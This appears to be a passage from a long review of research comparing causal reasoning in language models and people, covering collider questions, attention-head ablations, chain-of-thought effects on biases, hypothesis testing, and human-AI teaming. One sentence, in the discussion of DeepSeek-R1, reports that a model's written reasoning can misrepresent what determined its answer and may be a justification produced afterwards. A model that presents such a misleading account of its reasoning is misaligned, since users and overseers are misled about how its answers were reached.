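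People chose the correct answer 71% of the time overall, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) scored 90% and GPT-5.2 (2025) scored 87%. *Contextual Effects in LLM and Human Causal Reasoning*, a 2025 workshop abstract that appears to describe an earlier stage of the same work, reported that people were far more accurate than the models.

Gemma-4-12b (2026) resembled people most, although it scored only 61%. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the questions into 11 categories with two formats each and compared people's average accuracy in these 22 groups with the model's preference for the correct answer. The correlation was 0.89, the highest among 46 models, and mainly shows that people and gemma-4-12b did worse on the same kinds of question. Within the groups, agreement on individual questions was only moderate. That agreement persisted across models after the researchers allowed for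 how common the word sequences were, so simple word frequency doesn't explain it.

### Are the human errors really errors?

Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group to find out whether people had just been careless. They repeated questions that participants had got wrong, mixing them in with later ones, and asked participants to justify their second answer. People tended to repeat their mistakes and defended them. Their accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60.

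Some details of this retest are unclear. The paper gives the group size as 70 in one place and 49 in another. It also reports that a wrong first answer made a wrong second answer much more likely. That comparison requires repeating some questions that people had got right, but the procedure it describes repeats only the wrong ones. Still, random guessing would be unlikely to produce such consistent answers or the written defences.

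But people can also be consistent because they all understand the question differently from the researchers. Someone who reads that the stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. The assumption is less natural for a cup of coffee, which few people heat on a stove. On this reading, the participants used their knowledge of cooking to fill in a missing event, and "warmer" was a sensible prediction. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions are somewhat ambiguous, and their account of pattern matching includes filling in unstated context like this.

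The answer key also seems to be wrong for at least one question, in which a painting is to Ali's left and someone moves it left. The listed answer is that the painting is now to Ali's right, which 30% of people chose. A few questions like this would barely change the average, but an answer that differs from the key may not be a failure of reasoning.

An unstated event can't justify the mistakes about north and south, because turning around never changes where north is. Content has a smaller effect here than the stew example might suggest. People averaged 58% correct on questions about compass directions and nearby objects, and 64% when the objects were distant, such as cities. The two sets contained different questions, and their margins of error overlap slightly. Some individual questions showed the opposite pattern. For example, 65% of people knew that a box to the north stays north when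 Ali turns around, but only 50% knew this about Milwaukee.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers can open up a model in a way that they can't open up a person. Models process text in a series of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Studdiford and Lupyan wanted to know which heads made the answers humanlike: those that respond to the structure of a problem, or those that respond to its incidental content. They proceeded as follows:

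1. They wrote variations of each question. Three changed the structure and therefore the correct answer, for example by placing the painting south of Ali instead of north. Three changed only the content, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain.
2. They ran the model on a variation and recorded the activity of every attention head.
3. They ran the original question again but replaced the activity of a single head with its recorded activity from the variation. Everything before that head stayed the same.
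4. They measured how much this changed the model's preference for the correct answer over the wrong one.
5. After repeating this for all the heads and questions, they ranked the heads by whether structural or content changes had the larger effect.
6. They switched off the most content-sensitive heads by setting their output to zero, and measured how closely the model's answers still followed people's. They did the same with the most structure-sensitive heads and with heads chosen at random.

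As an invented example of steps 3 and 4, suppose the model's preference for the correct answer is 5 points. Replacing one head's activity with its activity from the "south" version lowers the preference to 2 points, while using its activity from the "mountain" version lowers it only to 4.5. The first drop is much larger, so this head responds mainly to structure.

In gemma-4-12b, switching off content-sensitive heads reduced the correlation with people by about 0.20 more than switching off the same number of structure-sensitive heads. This figure is an average over different numbers of heads, up to half of the model's total. Across the 15 models the researchers tested this way, the difference was about 0.14. Switching off structure-sensitive heads reduced the correlation about as little as switching off random heads. The activity of content-sensitive heads also predicted people's accuracy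 on held-out questions better than the activity of structure-sensitive heads did.

This is better evidence than a correlation between answers, because the researchers changed something inside the model and observed the result. It fits their view that models resemble people because both match patterns, by which they mean responding to the details of the situation described as well as its abstract form.

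The difference may also arise because content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything that follows. Across the 15 models, removing these heads also reduced accuracy more than removing the others did, so the models may have become less humanlike partly because they became worse at the task in general. Comparing the content-sensitive heads with random heads from the same layers would help to rule this out.

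Studdiford and Lupyan repeated the analysis with the questions that differed only in the object, such as stew or coffee, and found an even larger effect. But the design partly guarantees this result. When two questions differ by only one word, only the parts of a model that respond to that word can make it answer them differently, so removing those parts is bound to weaken any match with the differences in people's answers. The main set of questions is the fairer test because the questions also vary in structure.

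### From models to people

Even if content-sensitive heads make the models' answers humanlike, nobody observed what happened in the participants' minds. The argument about people is an analogy: people and models make similar errors, the models' errors come from matching patterns, so people's errors probably do too. This assumes that similar errors have similar causes, which is what the argument needs to show.

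The similarity could also come from the text that models learn from. People wrote that text, and it describes stew on stoves far more often than stew left to cool on tables. A model could learn from it to expect warm stew, while a person could reach the same answer by imagining Ali's plan to cook dinner. The answers would then match because both reflect what usually happens to stew, though the processes could be quite different.

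Studdiford and Lupyan's conclusion is about what people and models usually rely on for quick everyday judgments. They say the experiment doesn't show that the models lack world models, since the models also contain heads that respond to structure. They also don't claim that people can't reason abstractly, since a person who makes a mistake about north can reconsider and see that it was wrong.

The most accurate models make this question harder to answer. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 resembled people less because they avoided many human mistakes, but Wu and colleagues found in *CogGym* that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people more closely where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. OpenAI does not let outside researchers inspect GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-R1's developer has published the model, but Studdiford and Lupyan used it through an online service and did not examine its internals. Studdiford and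 Lupyan suggest that such models still match patterns and have learned to choose abstractions that suit the task, but their data are also consistent with the better models following structured rules more often.

DeepSeek-R1 provides one further clue because it writes out its reasoning. It wrote more on questions that people often got wrong, even after the researchers took the type of question into account. This shows that some of the same questions were hard for both R1 and people, which the answers of other models had already suggested. But Shah and colleagues warn that writing more doesn't imply the same mental process as a person thinking for longer, and that written reasoning can misrepresent what determined a model's answer. A model may settle on an answer first and then produce a justification for it.

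### Can matching behaviour explain the mind?

Some cognitive scientists reject the whole approach. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that researchers should use AI as a source of concepts, proofs and simulations that help them build theories, and shouldn't mistake AI systems for minds. In a talk abstract on the Society for Mathematical Psychology's website, they call current AI systems "at best decoys" that distort people's picture of their own thinking.

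According to the Dutch-language site Neerlandistiek (2024), part of their case is a mathematical proof that learning a model of human cognition from examples of behaviour is NP-hard, even if the model only has to be approximately right. No known method for solving NP-hard problems stays practical in every case as the problem grows. A company that trains a system on more and more human behaviour therefore has no general guarantee that the system will come to think as people do.

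The theorem applies when researchers make no assumptions about the kind of model they are looking for, but psychologists do make them, for example that people can hold only a few cases in mind at once. The theorem also concerns the difficulty of the general task, so it can't show that a particular model works differently from a person. Studdiford and Lupyan could be right about pattern matching even if no one could reliably build a complete artificial mind.

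Shah and colleagues take the more moderate position that language models can help to explain human thinking, but that a close match in one model shows at most that a certain kind of system can produce humanlike answers. To learn which features matter, researchers need to compare models that differ in known ways, such as training or design, and to use questions on which rival explanations predict different answers. A high average match can hide a failure on those questions, as it did on the collider.

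Researchers also have to decide which measurements of models and people to compare. Studdiford and Lupyan compared how strongly a model preferred the correct answer with the share of people who gave it. But the 31% of people who said that the soup gets colder may have been unsure or certain, and a single model's degree of preference is comparable only to the unsure answers. Asking people how confident they were would help to distinguish the two.

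A small change to the stew question could similarly distinguish pattern matching from an assumption about Ali's plans. The researchers could add that Ali leaves the stew on the table all evening. If people had assumed that Ali would heat it, most should now say that it gets colder. If stew and a hot stove together are enough to suggest warmth, many should keep giving the same wrong answer. Testing the models on the new version too would show whether their answers change when people's do.

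## What changes a model's causal habits?

Researchers can change a model's answers about causes by asking it to reason first, rewording the question, giving it a procedure to follow or training it further. These methods often make the model more accurate. They can also make it more like people on one measure and less like them on another.

### Reasoning before answering

On the collider questions, chain-of-thought prompting helped the models that had done worst the most. Dettki reports that the rank correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's (2025) answers and the students' rose by 0.50 to 0.85 when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) already had a correlation of about 0.85 under direct prompting, and chain-of-thought added little or nothing.

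The strongest models may gain little from an instruction to reason because they already do so. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons by default before it answers, even under direct prompting. For a model like this, both conditions in the experiment involve reasoning, and only the instruction differs.

Chain-of-thought prompting also made the weaker models' answers more consistent with one another. The lowest leave-one-out R² was 0.28 under direct prompting, from Flash-Lite, and 0.69 under chain-of-thought, from Claude 3 Haiku (2024). The median rose only from 0.933 to 0.941.

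Chain-of-thought reasoning had mixed effects on the two human errors. Claude 3 Haiku and Flash-Lite began to explain away when they reasoned first, while GPT-4o (2024) and o3-mini (2025), which already explained away strongly, sometimes did so slightly less. Most models with a Markov violation improved, but Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) got worse. Dettki and colleagues found that chain-of-thought strengthened explaining away in many of the full set of more than 20 models, although most were already well above the students' level of about 0.1.

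So reasoning can make a model's answers more like people's overall, even while those answers show less of one human bias. The table below uses the headache example again, with the invented group of people who make both errors. The invented model gives muddled answers at first and correct ones after reasoning.

| Question | People | Model, direct | Model, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache, neither cause present | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
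| Headache, both causes present | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Flu, given a headache and alcohol | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Flu, given a headache and no alcohol | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Flu, given no headache | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| **Rank correlation with people** | | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Explaining away** | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Before reasoning, the model explains away by almost the same amount as people, but this is a coincidence, since it also puts the chance of a headache at 60% when neither cause is present. After it reasons, its five answers fall in the same order as people's, but it explains away nearly four times as much.

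Chain-of-thought reasoning also affected how much models allowed for unmentioned causes. Some models had treated the named causes as weaker than the students did, and expected the effect to occur without them. With chain-of-thought, these models relied on the named causes as much as the students did, or slightly more. Models that already relied almost entirely on the named causes either did not change or relied on them slightly less.

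### Random names and irrelevant sentences

Dettki and colleagues also tested the models on prompts with random variable names, irrelevant sentences or both, none of which should affect the answers.

Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and made Markov violations more common, though they remained less common than in people. Chain-of-thought largely restored explaining away. The models' answers fit a single causal network least well when irrelevant text was combined with random names, perhaps because the prompt then contained neither a familiar story nor a clean description.

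Dettki and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed across the eight conditions in explaining away, Markov violations, reliance on the named causes or consistency with a single net. Flash-Lite's results varied widely under direct prompting but became much more stable with chain-of-thought. This suggests that Flash-Lite could often work out the answer but failed to when it had to reply at once, which is a problem of performance more than competence.

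No students answered the altered prompts, so these results can't show whether models are more easily distracted than people. A misleading sentence about the causes could also affect answers differently from an irrelevant one.

### Does more reasoning remove biases?

Reasoning should help with a collider question because the question gives a model a graph to work through. Many other human biases involve no such calculation. Psychologists often attribute them to quick, intuitive judgments that careful thought can correct. If models work the same way, longer reasoning should weaken these biases. Kraishan (2026) tested this prediction in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*.

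None of the six biases in the study concerns causal inference. Confirmation bias comes closest, because someone who looks only for evidence that supports a suspected cause may never discover that it is the wrong one.

Kraishan took 30 management scenarios from an existing test, five for each bias. Each scenario came in two versions with the same relevant information, and one version added something meant to trigger the bias, such as a number mentioned before an estimate. Seven models, released in 2025 or later, answered each version ten times by choosing from a numbered scale. With different limits on reasoning, this came to 12,350 answers. The score for each scenario was:

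Bias score = k × (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

k is either 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction typical of people. Suppose that mentioning a high number moves a model's average answer from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-option scale. People's answers would also move up, so the score is 1.6 divided by 10, or 0.16.

Kraishan requested reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded how many tokens the models used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 tokens at the 1,024 limit and 620 at the 8,192 limit. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 at all three limits above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 reasoned even with a limit of 0, and often exceeded the 1,024 limit. Someone looking only at the limits would wrongly think that GPT-5.1 reasoned eight times as much at 8,192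 as at 1,024.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the biases in any model. In all four model families, bias was slightly larger with reasoning than without it. The average difference was 0.03, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157). These are the average scores for each bias, across all models and limits:

| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
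| Anchoring | Make estimates that are too close to a number they have just seen | 0.16 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.59 |
| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 |
| Escalation of commitment | Persist with a failing decision because they have already invested in it | −0.07 |
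| Availability | Overestimate how common something is if examples come easily to mind | −0.04 |

With just five scenarios per bias, only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. Anchoring ran in the human direction, but framing ran in the opposite direction. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment also ran opposite to the human direction in all seven models. Models without reasoning showed these reversals too, so reasoning did not create them. But in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the overall score moved slightly further from the human direction as the models reasoned more.

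A reversed score is not always a mistake. Kraishan suggests that the models may simply be maximising the expected payoff when tested for loss aversion. If so, the study counts a reasonable choice as its largest bias, and the average size of the biases is a poor measure of how well the models reasoned.

The study also covers a limited amount of reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 provide the cleanest comparison because each answered with and without reasoning, but they reasoned for only a few hundred tokens. Much longer reasoning might have a different effect.

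Kraishan also asked the models to restate every number in the question before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but the average reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and was statistically borderline (p = 0.057).

### Looking for evidence against a guess

Confirmation bias can also affect which evidence a model collects. *Failing to Falsify* adapts a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told participants that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced an answer, and those six had mostly tested numbers that contradicted their current guess.

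In the version for models, the rules vary and the model alternates between stating its guess and testing three numbers. Suppose the rule is that all the numbers are even, and the model is shown 12, −36, −36. It guesses that the last two numbers must be equal. If it tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, both fit the rule, and it keeps its wrong guess. If it tests 2, 4, 6, which should fail under its guess, it learns that these numbers also fit, so the guess must be wrong.

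The researchers measured confirmation bias by dividing the number of tests that didn't fit the model's guess by the number that did. A ratio below 1 means that the model mostly chose tests that fit its guess. Such tests can still expose a wrong guess. If the guess is "all even" and the true rule is "all divisible by 4", testing 2, 4, 6 exposes the error because the sequence fits the guess but breaks the rule. But most of the hidden rules in this study were broad, which makes tests that don't fit the guess more useful.

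The study reports results for eleven models, counting each of three sizes of Qwen3 (2025) twice, once with reasoning and once without. The others include GPT-4o (2024), Llama 3.3 70B (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played 80 games with up to 45 tests. All eleven had ratios below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and models with higher ratios tended to do better.

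With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games, up from 33%, but its bias did not shrink. Its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, which means it tested its guesses in a more one-sided way.

The researchers then tried two kinds of advice that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test numbers with the opposite feature. The "dual goal" version asks for two rules, one for numbers that fit and one for numbers that don't. The table shows the average share of games solved, calculated from the results for individual models:

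| | Models that reasoned first | Models that answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 42% | 19% |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Dual goal | 57% | 13% |

The average improvement from 42% to 56% given in the study's summary applies only to the models that reasoned first. Among the models that answered directly, one kind of advice helped a little, the other did harm, and neither significantly changed the ratio of tests.

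The researchers also tried "think in opposites" on the blicket detector, because rules about numbers are not causal. They used four or eight objects and added a third rule, under which the machine switches on only if exactly one blicket is on it. The advice raised success by about 9 percentage points on average among models that reasoned first. Qwen3-32B improved most, from 57% to 86%, while QwQ-32B went only from 80% to 82%. Models that answered directly gained almost nothing on average.

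These results show that advice can improve how a model experiments, but they don't show that the improvement came entirely from reduced confirmation bias. The advice to "Think in opposites" also gives the model a clear procedure, and on the number task it led Qwen3-8B to write about 58% more per turn. Longer answers can't fully explain the improvement, though, because QwQ-32B wrote less with the advice and still found more of the number rules.

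### Adding a plan and a monitor

Some remedies move part of the task outside the model. GX-Chen and colleagues, for example, had ordinary code eliminate hypotheses about the blicket detector. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* describes a different kind of support, tested on a machine whose rule changes without warning. At first, the machine needs objects A and B together to activate. After a set number of successful activations, it needs C, D and E instead.

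The researchers compared three versions of an agent, all of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) to choose actions:

- The basic agent received a description of the task, including both conjunctive and disjunctive rules.
- The second version added a plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence, and verify the answer.
- The third version added monitors to the plan. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the agent's recent steps for signs of trouble, such as a rule that had stopped working. If it rated the evidence at 6 or more out of 10, the system told the agent that the rule seemed to have changed and added a stage for investigating this.

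When the rule stayed the same, all three versions solved every conjunctive and disjunctive game. Unlike many earlier models, Sonnet 4.5 showed no difficulty with conjunctive rules. The instructions may have helped by naming the conjunctive rule, so the agent did not have to think of it.

The changing rule was harder. Each version played 50 games with a limit of 75 actions:

| | Basic agent | With plan | With plan and monitors |
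|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the rule changed (always correct) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Answered at the change, before seeing any new evidence (always wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Saw new evidence and answered correctly | 22 of 30 | 31 of 33 | 41 of 43 |
| Correct overall | 70% | 68% | 90% |

The plan raised accuracy from 73% to 94% in games where the agent saw evidence of the change. The basic agent made eight errors in these games, and each time it named all five objects as blickets. It had apparently noticed that the old rule no longer worked but had not narrowed down the new one.

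But the plan did not improve accuracy overall. It led the agent to activate the machine more often, so the rule changed in more games, and the agent often answered before discovering the change. The monitors reduced these premature answers from 28% of games to 6%, but they barely improved accuracy once the agent had seen the new evidence.

People wrote the agent's monitors in advance, and one of them checked specifically for a changed rule, so the agent did not have to think of that possibility itself. The researchers present this as a way for an agent to expand the set of explanations it can consider, which overstates what the agent did. A fairer test would involve a kind of change that nobody had written a monitor for.

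The benefit did not clearly extend to two other tests. When the correct objects switched the machine on only 70% of the time, the basic agent and the agent with the plan each solved 77% of games, and the version with monitors solved 73%. A monitor often detected that the results were unreliable, but this did not help the agent work out which objects mattered. When the order of the objects mattered, the version with monitors solved 30% of games and the basic agent 20%, a difference that could be due to chance.

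The gains may also be smaller elsewhere. The researchers, who all work at Amigo AI, refined the agent and the task together over many runs. They chose accuracy after new evidence as their main measure only after seeing early results. They tested only Anthropic's models, so a different model might need the plan more, or not at all.

### Training better habits, or more human ones

Advice and monitors work only while they are in place. To make the habit of seeking contrary evidence last, *Failing to Falsify* collected 72,000 tests that a model had chosen while following the "think in opposites" advice, then trained a model to choose the same tests without seeing the advice.

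This training raised Qwen3-32B's success on the number task from 41% to 64%, about as high as giving it the advice directly. On the blicket detector, which was not part of the training, its success rose from 57% to 77%, compared with 86% with direct advice. So some of what it learned about testing number rules carried over to finding causes.

The smaller Qwen3-8B improved even more on the number task when it learned from the larger model's tests, from 21% to 59%. But little of this carried over to the blicket detector, where it gained at most 6 points, which could be chance. So the evidence that this training improves causal discovery comes from a single model.

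Developers can also train a model to behave more like people, errors included. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (2024) that they had trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text and trained the model to predict what the participant chose at each step. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than existing psychological models did, and it also did well on some tasks with new stories or altered designs.

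Critics question whether predicting choices amounts to explaining them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that Centaur can recall far longer strings of digits than people can, which suggests it does not share the limits of human memory. Similarly, a model can match most human answers on the collider without making either human error, so good predictions across many experiments would not show whether Centaur had acquired those errors. To find out, researchers would need to give it the eleven collider questions and measure explaining away and Markov violations separately.

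## Should AI systems reason about causes as people do?

The researchers who built Centaur wanted a model that chooses as people do, mistakes included, while a hospital buying a system to help with diagnosis presumably wants one that makes fewer mistakes than its doctors. Both might call their system "aligned" with people, because the word has several meanings.

### Four meanings of alignment

A system can give the same answers as people, represent the world internally as people do, give correct answers, or act in line with human values and intentions. Most of the experiments so far have measured the first, called behavioural alignment. The second is representational alignment, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines as how far the internal representations of two systems agree.

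One common way to measure representational alignment is to compare which things each system treats as alike:

1. Researchers present the same items to both systems, for example the words "flu", "cold" and "hangover".
2. They record the activity inside each system, such as brain activity in a person, and calculate how much it differs between each pair of items.
3. They correlate the two lists of differences.

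The correlation is high if, in both systems, flu and a cold produce similar activity and a hangover produces different activity. The method works even when the systems have no parts in common. Neuroscientists have used it to compare how monkeys' and people's brains respond to the same pictures.

Four invented health apps show how the meanings differ. Each estimates how likely flu is in someone who has a headache and has been drinking. In the earlier example, the correct answer was 54%, and the invented group of people who made both human errors answered 62%.

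| What the app shares with people or gets right | Its answer | How it produces the answer | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers as people | 62% | Looks it up in a table of survey results | Its maker's overpriced pills |
| Same representations as people | 38% | Represents flu, alcohol and headaches as people do, but a fault in the last step reports the chance of not having flu | Its maker's overpriced pills |
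| Correct answers | 54% | Multiplies probabilities, with nothing like a human concept of illness | Its maker's overpriced pills |
| Human values | 30% | Applies a crude rule of thumb | A cheap flu test, with a warning that the estimate is rough |

The fault in the app with human representations must be in its last step, where it turns those representations into answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that two systems must give the same answers if they have identical representations and turn them into answers in the same way.

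In practice, systems have each kind of alignment to some degree, and one kind is weak evidence of another. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that checking a model's outputs can't show whether it will keep acting on human values outside the test. In a small example from the kidney study, the models rated a patient's responsibility for a harmful habit almost exactly as people did, but seldom allocated the kidney as people did.

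### Reasons to want human-like reasoning

People who rely on an AI system have to guess where it will be right, and they tend to guess as they would about another person. Someone who sees a colleague solve a hard statistics problem will trust her with an easy one. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, an article about a 2024 study, reports that this approach fails for language models because their strengths don't follow human patterns. Better models can make the problem worse, because their good answers lead people to trust them on related questions that they then get wrong. A system that reasoned like a person would fail in more familiar places, so its users would know what to check.

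Matching answers are not enough for this, however. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a choice between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others as a routine or practical one. The researchers started from a theory in which people value each product like this:

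Value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

According to the theory, people who think of a purchase as a treat give more weight to quality and less to price. The models' choices fitted this prediction. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the prompt suggested a treat.

Sun and colleagues then varied the prices and qualities slightly to estimate how much weight ten of the models gave to each. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both predicted changes, about what one would expect if each weight had risen or fallen at random. In 12%, both changes went the wrong way. Many models apparently just shifted towards the expensive product. A user who had seen only the models' choices would expect a price rise to deter them less when buying a treat, and would often be wrong. No people took this test,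 so the comparison depends on the theory being right about people.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in tasks where models learned from the results of earlier choices. The models' overall choices resembled people's, but came from a strong tendency to react to the most recent results.

Human-like reasoning could also make explanations easier to follow. A doctor can check the claim that a patient's headache comes from dehydration, but she can do little with a list of numbers from inside a network. This benefit requires a system to share people's concepts, but not their errors. Becoming more like people may not steadily improve a system's performance, though. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied 491 computer vision systems and found that those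 with representations either very like or very unlike people's learned better from a few examples than those in between. They didn't test causal reasoning, but if the same pattern held there, making a system slightly more human-like could make it perform worse.

Copying human errors is easiest to justify when a model stands in for people. Wu and colleagues mention pilot studies for psychology experiments and product tests as possible uses. But in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models that simulated participants in business experiments showed biases in the same direction as people's but came closer to the best decision, such as the most profitable amount of stock to order. GPT-4 (2023) and Qwen-72B came closest to the human answers.

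Such a difference can mislead whoever runs the simulation. Suppose a health agency uses simulated patients to test whether a leaflet stops people from believing in a useless supplement. If the simulated patients never believed in the supplement, the leaflet can't improve their judgment, and the agency may reject a leaflet that would have helped real people.

### When a system copies human errors

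An adviser that makes the same errors as its user is much less helpful. Suppose a doctor has seen 40 of 50 patients recover after taking a useless drug, and has hardly any records of patients who didn't take it. She believes the drug works. A system with the same illusion of causality would confirm her belief, giving her what looks like a second opinion. If it instead pointed out that patients recover just as often without the drug, she would have a reason to reconsider.

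A shared system can also spread an error widely. If 100 clinics face the same question and each clinic's doctor independently has a 20% chance of getting it wrong, about 20 clinics will be wrong, and the other 80 may notice. If all the clinics follow a single system with the same error rate, an average of 20 will still be wrong, but there is a 20% chance that all 100 are wrong and nobody notices. Later models could then learn the mistake from what the clinics publish.

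The contrast is smaller in real life because doctors' errors are not independent either. Doctors read the same journals, and a bias pushes most people in the same direction. Still, doctors differ from one another more than copies of one model do. In *CogGym*, a model's repeated answers to one question varied less than people's answers did.

Training on human text doesn't guarantee that a model will copy a particular error. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) notes that models given written descriptions of lotteries give too much weight to unlikely prizes, as people do, although the correct calculation is easy. But most recent models avoided both human errors on the collider, so researchers have to test for each bias separately.

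### Can a person and a system correct each other?

Dettki and colleagues suggest that models could complement people where human biases cause trouble. The benefit would depend on how far their errors overlap. This table assumes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a drug caused a rash, and a person and a system that are each wrong in 20 of 100 cases:

| | Errors coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never overlap |
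|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Only the person wrong | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Only the system wrong | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 4 | 0 |

Suppose a person and an AI system each judge the same 100 cases and each get 20 wrong. If they make the same errors, the system adds nothing. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4 cases, because 20% of 20% is 4%. They disagree in 32 cases, and each disagreement shows that one of them has made a mistake.

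The person still has to work out which one. If she chooses correctly in a share s of the disagreements, the number of errors in 100 cases is:

Errors = 4 + 32 × (1 − s)

Tossing a coin (s = 0.5) gives 20 errors, as many as she would make by always sticking with her own answer. Choosing correctly three quarters of the time reduces the total to 12, and only perfect choices reduce it to 4.

A more accurate system makes her job harder. Suppose the system is wrong in only 10 cases, while she is still wrong in 20. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 26 cases and are both wrong in 2. If she always accepted the system's answer, she would make 10 errors. To do better, she has to settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly.

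Fully independent errors are also unlikely, because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and the person and the system each get 5% of the easy cases and 35% of the hard cases wrong. Each is still wrong in 20% of cases overall. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong in about 6% of cases instead of 4%.

To benefit from the difference, the person should write down her own answer before she sees the system's. Otherwise she may shift her answer towards the system's and lose many of the disagreements she could have learned from. She and the system also need to answer the same question. If she allows for unmentioned causes and the system doesn't, they may disagree even though both have reasoned correctly.

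The doctor then needs a way to settle the disagreement, such as a further test or knowledge of where each of them tends to go wrong. For example, someone who knows that people often link independent causes has a reason to prefer the answer of a model like o3 (2025), which treated them as independent. This takes time and effort that a busy doctor may not have.

People may also rely on the system too much or too little. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building machines that learn and think with people*, warn that AI systems could weaken critical thinking, and they suggest designs that make users think before accepting an answer. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) raises the concern that people may not want to rely on a system that doesn't think as they do, however well it performs.

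The collider studies can't show whether teams of people and models would do better, because people and models answered separately. Dettki and colleagues leave such teams to future work. To test them directly, researchers would tell participants the leak, the causal strengths and how common each cause is, so that every question had a correct answer. Participants would answer before and after seeing a model's estimate, and the researchers would compare the final answers with those of the person alone and the model alone. The comparison with the model matters because a team can do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone.

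### The danger of considering only the stated causes

A system that avoids human errors can make others. Suppose a diagnostic program has information about two causes of headaches, flu and alcohol, each with a strength of 0.8. A patient has a headache and hasn't been drinking. The boiler in the patient's home is leaking carbon monoxide, which also causes headaches, but the program has no information about the leak.

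If 5% of people have flu, then 50 of every 1,000 non-drinkers have it. The program's conclusion depends on its leak, the chance of a headache without either stated cause:

| | Leak of 0 | Leak of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Headaches among the 50 people with flu | 40 | 41 |
| Headaches among the 950 people without flu | 0 | 95 |
| Probability of flu, given a headache | 100% | 30% |

With a leak of 0, the program treats flu as certain and sends the patient home to rest near the boiler. With a leak of 0.1, it gives flu a probability of only 30%. The program still has no information about carbon monoxide, but this estimate gives the doctor a good reason to look for another cause.

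Dettki and colleagues raise this concern because most of the models they tested relied on the stated causes more than the students did. But a model might be more open to unstated causes when interpreting a patient's symptoms than when reading a short story about interest rates. The danger in real diagnosis is plausible, but their study didn't test it, because none of their questions had a hidden cause that a good reasoner should have suspected.

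Copying people wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If the true figures are a leak of 0.1 and a strength of 0.8, the students' fitted values of 0.24 and 0.63 would put the probability of flu at 14%, which is too low. Those values came from other topics, though, and the students might well have made different assumptions about headaches. In a sealed machine that only two switches can turn on, a leak of 0 is correct. A good system would adjust its leak to the situation, whether or not people do the same.

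### Reasoning well and predicting human mistakes

A system could also reason well while accurately modeling how its user reasons. Collins and colleagues call such a system a thought partner. They want it to understand its user's goals, limits and false beliefs, to behave in ways the user can understand, and to have accurate knowledge of the world. They also distinguish human-centric systems, designed around people's needs, from human-like ones, which may lead users to credit them with intentions they don't have.

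Their clearest example is WatChat, a program that explains why a piece of computer code produced a surprising result. It works roughly as follows:

1. It considers various mistaken beliefs that a programmer might have about how the code works.
2. It infers which mistake would have led the programmer to expect a different result.
3. It gives an explanation that corrects that mistake.

A medical version could help the doctor who believes in the useless drug. It would calculate that the drug has no effect, infer that she has overlooked the patients who recovered without it, and show her those records. It would have to predict her illusion without making the same error. Collins and colleagues also describe possible medical partners, but wrote in 2024 that no system yet met their criteria in medicine. Their paper is a proposal, with no new experiment showing that such partners improve people's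 decisions.

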